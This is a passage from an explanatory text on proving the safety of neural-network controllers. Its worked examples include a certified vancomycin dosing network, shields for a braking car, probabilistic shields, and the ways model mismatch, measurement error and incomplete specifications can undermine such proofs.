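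### A certified dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to medicine. The antibiotic vancomycin treats severe infections but can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. A neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours, based on the patient's current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

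In their model, a dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which it falls again, and the effects of successive doses add up. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If each unit of the drug adds at most k to the concentration, c is the current concentration and C is the highest safe one, the network has to satisfy

c + k · (dose) ≤ C whenever 0 ≤ c ≤ C.

For example, suppose the limit is 30 mg per litre and every 100 mg of the drug adds at most 1.5 mg per litre. At a concentration of 18 mg per litre, the network may then give at most 800 mg.

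This condition concerns a single decision, but it implies safety for any number of doses. The doses are far enough apart that each one peaks before the next is given. After that peak, the drug from earlier doses only declines, so the concentration can't exceed c plus the rise from the new dose. "The concentration is at most C" is therefore an inductive invariant, and it also holds between doses.

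The condition is linear in the concentration and the dose, so the network verifier Marabou can check it. Sirman and colleagues proved the rest, including the induction over the doses, in the proof assistant Rocq. They trained the network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, on data from 50 simulated patients. The check covers ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. Because k depends on how quickly a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, Marabou has to repeat the check for each patient's values.

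Marabou's result is an axiom in the Rocq proof, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The theorem also counts only the doses that the network gives, not any drug already in the blood at the start. The same argument would cover that drug as long as its concentration is already falling. The condition sets only an upper limit on the dose, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

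### Finding an invariant for a given network

The methods so far need a candidate invariant. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, present a way to find one for a controller that nobody may change, such as a finished product that a manufacturer submits to a regulator. They look for a forward-invariant set, which is a set of states that no step leaves.

Song and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which can bound a whole step of the closed loop, network and dynamics together. Zhou and Tripakis found this infeasible in 2023 with the network verifiers they tried. However, α,β-CROWN needs a box as its starting set, and closed sets are rarely boxes. Song and colleagues therefore train a second, invertible network to change the coordinates, much as switching to the spare distance m straightened the curved edge of v² ≤ 16d.

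The candidate is a fixed cube in the new coordinates. Training adjusts the coordinates until sampled states stay in the cube, while also searching for states that still leave it. Then α,β-CROWN tries to prove that one step from anywhere in the cube ends in the cube. If it succeeds, the corresponding set in the original coordinates is also invariant, because the change of coordinates is invertible.

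The method found a closed set for each of 45 controllers. The last column compares the volume of these sets with a size that experts had chosen beforehand:

| System | State components | Controllers | Volume relative to preferred size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 52% to 73% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 20 | 4% to 150% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 5 | 0.016% to 0.025% |

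An adapted version of an earlier method found no invariants. However, that method normally adjusts the controller along with the invariant set, and Song and colleagues had to turn off the controller adjustments for the comparison.

The trials tested only whether the sets were closed, not whether they contained particular initial states and excluded unsafe ones. Closure alone is easier to achieve, because a controller that steadies a system often has some small closed set around the resting point. On average, the aircraft sets extend at least as far as the experts wanted in three of the six components, but they fill only about 0.3% of the smallest box around them, so a box of initial states would have to be very small to fit inside.

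### Direct proof compared with shielding

Teuber and colleagues contrast their method with shielding but do not compare the two in an experiment. The methods differ most clearly at runtime, when a verified network needs no further checks but the shields of Zhu and colleagues slowed most systems down by a few percent. A direct proof takes time before the system runs, from 17 minutes to five and a half hours for each of the aircraft networks.

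A shield has the advantage if the network will be retrained, because it works with any network, including one that is still learning. A direct proof applies to one set of weights, and changing a single number can invalidate it, as in the two-neuron network. With VerSAILLE, the envelope remains valid and only the network check must be rerun, but even a two-minute check is too slow to repeat after every training update.

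A shield can also make use of a network that is mostly safe. A direct proof fails for the car-following network that takes unsafe actions in 3% of the states, but a shield would have to intervene only in those states. The two approaches can be combined because Mosaic lists all the unsafe regions, so a designer can retrain the network there or have a fallback controller take over only there.

Both approaches use the invariant to determine which actions count as safe, but an overly cautious invariant affects them differently. The shield based on v² ≤ 8d, for example, forces the car to brake when it is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. A direct proof with the same invariant fails for a network that keeps its speed there, but the designer can retry the proof with v² ≤ 16d without changing how the network drives.

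## When the real system differs from the model

The shielding theorem assumes that the model allows for everything the real system can do. Rain can break this assumption for the car. Suppose full braking slows it at only 6 m/s² on a wet road, while the shield still uses v² ≤ 16d, which is correct for braking at 8 m/s². At 50 m and 20 m/s, the controller proposes to keep the speed constant. The shield predicts the state (30, 20), where a car on a dry road needs 25 m to stop, and accepts the proposal. On the wet road the car needs 20²/12 = 33.3 m, so it can no longer avoid a crash.

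The controller goes on proposing a constant speed, and from the next decision onwards the shield overrides it with full braking:

| Time (s) | State (d, v) | Stopping distance in the model (m) | Stopping distance on the wet road (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (50, 20) | 25 | 33.3 |
| 1 | (30, 20) | 25 | 33.3 |
| 2 | (13, 14) | 12.25 | 16.3 |
| 3 | (2, 8) | 4 | 5.3 |

The car is still inside the invariant after two seconds. It leaves only at three seconds, when it is 2 m from the obstacle, and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s even though every calculation was correct for the model.

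### Planning for the worst case

One remedy is to include bad roads in the model. The designer treats braking strength as a disturbance and assumes only that full braking slows the car at 6 m/s² or more. As on the sloping road in an earlier section, the weakest braking determines the invariant, which shrinks from v² ≤ 16d to v² ≤ 12d.

The new shield makes the car more cautious on every road. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the dry-road shield allows accelerations up to 1.61 m/s², but the new one requires the car to brake at 0.89 m/s² or harder, even when the road is dry.

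This remedy also requires the designer to know how bad the worst case is. The weaker the brakes might be, the smaller the invariant:

| Weakest full braking (m/s²) | Invariant | Stopping distance from 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | v² ≤ 16d | 25 |
| 6 | v² ≤ 12d | 33.3 |
| 2 | v² ≤ 4d | 100 |
| 1.5 | v² ≤ 3d | 133 |
| 0 | v = 0 and d ≥ 0 | never stops |

If the car starts at 20 m/s between 100 and 200 m from the obstacle, the invariant for a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² just contains all the initial states. For 1.5 m/s², no inductive invariant can prove that all of them are safe, because a car starting at 100 m would crash in the worst case. If the brakes might fail completely, only parked cars are safe.

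In other systems, the largest robust controlled invariant is empty. For example, the earlier point moves from x to x + a + w, and its possible successors always fill an interval of length 2. If all positions more than 0.9 from the origin are unsafe, the safe interval has length only 1.8, so no state has a safe action.

### Learning the model from data

Measurements can replace a guess about the worst case, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. The recovery-based shield of Goodall and Belardinelli, which learns the system's motion with a Gaussian process, is an example. Its theorem makes three assumptions about the learned model and the system:

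- The motion and the fallback controller are Lipschitz continuous, so small changes in the state have limited effects.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's errors stay within the bounds it calculates.
- The predicted states follow a normal distribution closely enough that any difference is negligible.

The model's error bounds are wrong with probability δ. If they are right, the system violates its safety condition with probability at most ε.

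Goodall and Belardinelli checked the third assumption by drawing 5,000 samples for each predicted step. Most predictions passed in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, but in one obstacle course every prediction from the 12th step to the 20th was measurably skewed. A sample of this size is large enough to detect even small deviations. But the shield relies on regions that should contain 99.99% of outcomes, and 5,000 samples would include, on average, only 0.5 outcomes outside such a region, so the test provides little evidence about the rare cases that matter most.

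The method is fast enough to use because it assumes a normal distribution. If a shield used sampling instead, it would have to simulate about 46,000 futures without a failure before each decision to show with 99% confidence that the risk of failure is below 0.0001.

In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with CPO and with PPO-Lag, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training. Here are the average rewards on four of the ten tasks, with the share of safe runs at the end of training in brackets:

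| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving up a hill | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Passing an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Driving with a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |

On the obstacle course, PPO-Lag earned the most by violating the safety condition in every run. On the cart, safety cost the shielded system most of the reward. The comparison isn't quite fair to CPO and PPO-Lag, which had no fallback controller or invariant to start from. The proven bounds for the ten tasks range from 90% to 99%, so the observed safety was better than the theorem promises. (The table of results gives the accepted risk per step as 0.00001, but these bounds match 0.0001.)

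Learning doesn't solve the wet-road problem if all the data comes from dry roads. The model's predictions for wet roads would be confident and wrong, which violates the second assumption. Adding data from wet roads helps only partly, because the theorem assumes that the disturbance at each step is independent of the earlier ones. Suppose half the data comes from wet days. A model that doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones would give weak braking an independent probability of 1/2 each second, so it would give three consecutive seconds of weak braking a probability of 1/8. But a wet road stays wet, so the actual probability is 1/2.

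Reusing data can also invalidate a guarantee. Suppose a designer tries 100 candidate sets, none of which is invariant, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck. The probability that at least one passes is 99.4%. This is why *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* calls for certifying a set with data collected independently of the data used to find it. The paper's guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, and the confidence applies to each certification separately.

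In that paper's experiments, an underpowered car had to build up momentum to climb a hill without leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds. For each of two learning algorithms, 9 of 30 training runs had no violations without the shield, and all 30 had none with it. With the shield, the number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. Thirty runs without a violation show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. The theorem adds little to this evidence because the experiments used a tuned safety margin instead of the one in the proof.

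### A small risk at every step

If each decision carries an independent crash risk of 0.0001, a car that makes one decision per second has a 30% chance of crashing within an hour and a 99% chance within 13 hours. A constant limit on the risk per step therefore guarantees nothing over unlimited time. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a limit that shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so that the sum of the limits stays finite. For a total risk of 10%, their formula allows a risk per step of only about 10⁻⁸ after 1,000 steps.

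For systems with random motion, a function β that bounds the probability of ever failing can take the place of an invariant. It assigns each state a number between 0 and 1 such that

- β(s) = 1 in every unsafe state, and
- in every other state s, the average of β over the possible successors, weighted by their probabilities, is at most β(s).

A run that starts in s then reaches an unsafe state with probability at most β(s). To see why, let each run stop when it reaches an unsafe state. The average of β over all runs never rises, so after n steps it is still at most β(s). Since β is 1 for runs that have failed and at least 0 for the others, the probability of failure within n steps is at most this average, and therefore at most β(s), for every n.

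An inductive invariant is the special case where β is 0 inside the set and 1 outside. The second condition then requires that a step from inside the set have no chance of leaving it.

Suppose a robot is x metres from a ledge, where x can be any real number, and falls if x ≤ 0. Each step takes it one metre further away with a probability of 80% and one metre closer with a probability of 20%. No inductive invariant exists, since enough bad luck can take the robot over the ledge from anywhere. But β = 4⁻ˣ, capped at 1, meets both conditions, because the average after a step is at most

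0.2 · 4⁻⁽ˣ⁻¹⁾ + 0.8 · 4⁻⁽ˣ⁺¹⁾ = (0.8 + 0.2) · 4⁻ˣ = 4⁻ˣ.

A robot that starts 5 m from the ledge therefore has at most a 1/1,024 chance of falling, however long it keeps moving. Unlike the car's crash risk, the robot's risk shrinks as it moves away from the ledge.

### Shields that accept some risk

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields for systems with finitely many states and known probabilities. They prove that a shield that allows some risk can't in general be both safe and fully permissive. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room A or room B. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room that is. A shield that allows every agent within the limit must therefore allow the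 fatal action in both rooms. But then it also allows an agent that would choose the fatal action in both and so always fails, because when the agent is in A, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in B.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that guarantee safety but give up some permissiveness. One kind starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of past decisions and permits each one if the total risk would stay within the limit even for the worst agent the shield allows. They extend another kind only between runs, because extending it during a run could break the guarantee even if each version is safe by itself.

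In a test on power management, with a risk limit of 5%, an agent trained without regard to safety produced these results:

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 77.1% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 47.9% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 84.8% |
| Extended between runs | 4.7% | 83.9% |

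The limit on each action had no effect here, even though the agent exceeded the total limit almost tenfold.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the coin-toss problem by making the agent divide a risk budget among the possible outcomes before it knows which will occur. For example, the agent could assign a budget of 100% to room A and 0% to room B, for an average of 50%. The fatal action is then available only in A. This extra choice lets the shield allow every safe strategy. Heck and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns shields that receive only the agent's actions.

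The same shield also works when the probabilities are unknown. The method computes an interval for each probability from samples and assumes the worst value within it. For example, if a car skids in 2 of 200 brakings, the observed rate is 1%, but a 95% interval extends from about 0.1% to 3.6%. With 20 skids in 2,000 brakings, the interval narrows to about 0.6% to 1.5%. If the specification allows a skid rate of at most 2%, only the larger sample is enough to show that the car meets it.

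Samples can't prove that an outcome is impossible, no matter how many are drawn without it. The method therefore requires either the set of possible outcomes or the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pacman. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Where a shield existed, it met the limit, and its rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as samples increased. Shields that used the observed rates directly often earned more with few samples, but frequently broke the limit. Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, so the measured safety rates are rough.

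The part of the system that matters for safety must have finitely many states. For the car, a designer would first have to divide distances and speeds into cells and bound the transition probabilities for every state in each cell.

### Errors in measurement and rounding

A shield checks measured states, which can differ from the true ones. Suppose the car's sensors can be wrong by up to 1 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. If they show 20 m/s, the car may be moving at 20.5 m/s and need 26.3 m to stop. The obstacle may also be 1 m closer than measured, so the measured distance must be at least 27.3 m to guarantee that the car can still stop.

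This correction is simple because full braking is the right emergency action whatever the true state. If the right action depends on the state, a measurement error also makes the action wrong. For the point that moves to x + a + w, the only action guaranteed to keep it in the interval from −1 to 1 is a = −x. If the controller knows x only to within 0.1, the next position can lie anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1, so the interval is no longer invariant.

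In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat measurement error as an adversary. They combine the sensor, the state estimate and a fixed controller into one closed loop whose only inputs are the errors and disturbances. They then solve an equation on a grid to find every state from which some sequence of errors leads to failure within a given time.

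In one example from Lin and colleagues, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds, provided the network's errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of those observed. With slightly wider bounds, covering 99.7%, the original controller failed, but controllers with other settings passed.

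The 99.68% figure is the proportion of images whose errors fall within the bounds, not the probability of a safe run. If the aircraft used ten images per second and their errors were independent, it would have a 47% chance of at least one error outside the bounds within 20 seconds. Such an error doesn't necessarily cause a failure, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Lin and colleagues' second example is a rover that navigates by camera in the dark, so its position becomes less certain until it turns on its headlights. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on the grid. These simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. The calculation also showed how long the rover could safely leave its lights off.

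Rounding in the runtime test is a much smaller error, but it can grow. Suppose a point moves from x to 2x + a, with a between −1 and 1, and must stay between −1 and 1. At x = 1, only a = −1 keeps it within these limits. If the true position is 1 + 10⁻¹⁷, a computer with 64-bit numbers stores it as exactly 1, and the test accepts it. The excess then at least doubles with every step, whatever the controller does, and after 57 steps the point is more than 1 beyond the limit. The test can prevent this by rounding in the safe direction, or by accepting only successors that lie inside the invariant by more than the largest possible rounding error.

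### States that nobody listed as unsafe

A controller can be unsafe even when the model is accurate if the specification is wrong. The proof rules out only the states in the unsafe set, which for the car are those with d < 0. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle ahead may be hit from behind, and the proof does not rule this out because no variable describes the traffic behind the car.

The unsafe set can also include a hazard but put its boundary in the wrong place. Suppose d is the distance to an obstacle, measured by a sensor mounted 1.5 m behind the front bumper. If the unsafe set is d < 0, a car could satisfy the proof with its bumper 1.5 m inside the obstacle. The unsafe set should be d < 1.5, with the invariant v² ≤ 16(d − 1.5). Adding a generous buffer everywhere only partly solves this problem, because a larger unsafe set leaves less room for an invariant.

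A controller can also be safe but useless, like one that never lets a parked car move. To prove that a system also reaches its goal, a designer needs a different argument, such as showing that some quantity, like the remaining distance, keeps falling until the system arrives.

### Testing and monitoring the assumptions

Defenders of formal proofs can reply that every controller depends on assumptions about the world, and that a proof at least makes them explicit. The proof for v² ≤ 16d assumes that full braking decelerates the car by at least 8 m/s². Engineers can test this assumption on different roads, and the car can check it while driving by comparing each predicted state with the measured one.

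On the wet road, such a monitor would detect the problem at the two-second mark, when the car is moving at 14 m/s instead of the predicted 12. The car then needs 16.3 m to stop and has only 13 m left, so the warning comes too late. The monitor could not have tested the assumption about full braking earlier, because the car had not braked before its safety depended on it.

A brake test at 50 m would have been early enough. After one second of full braking, the car would have been 33 m from the obstacle at 14 m/s, and the measured speed would have revealed the weaker brakes. The shield could then have switched to the invariant v² ≤ 12d, which this state satisfies. The switch would need no new proof, because v² ≤ 2Bd is an invariant for every braking strength B that the brakes can achieve.

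The switch works only if the car is still inside the new invariant when the monitor raises the alarm. A patch of ice after the brake test could still cause a crash, so the designer needs a worst-case margin for changes that happen faster than the car can detect them.

Checking the model's predictions against the real system doesn't reveal a hazard missing from the unsafe set, since every prediction can be correct until the accident. Engineers have to look for such hazards in other ways, for instance by studying near misses, and then repeat the proof with the corrected set.
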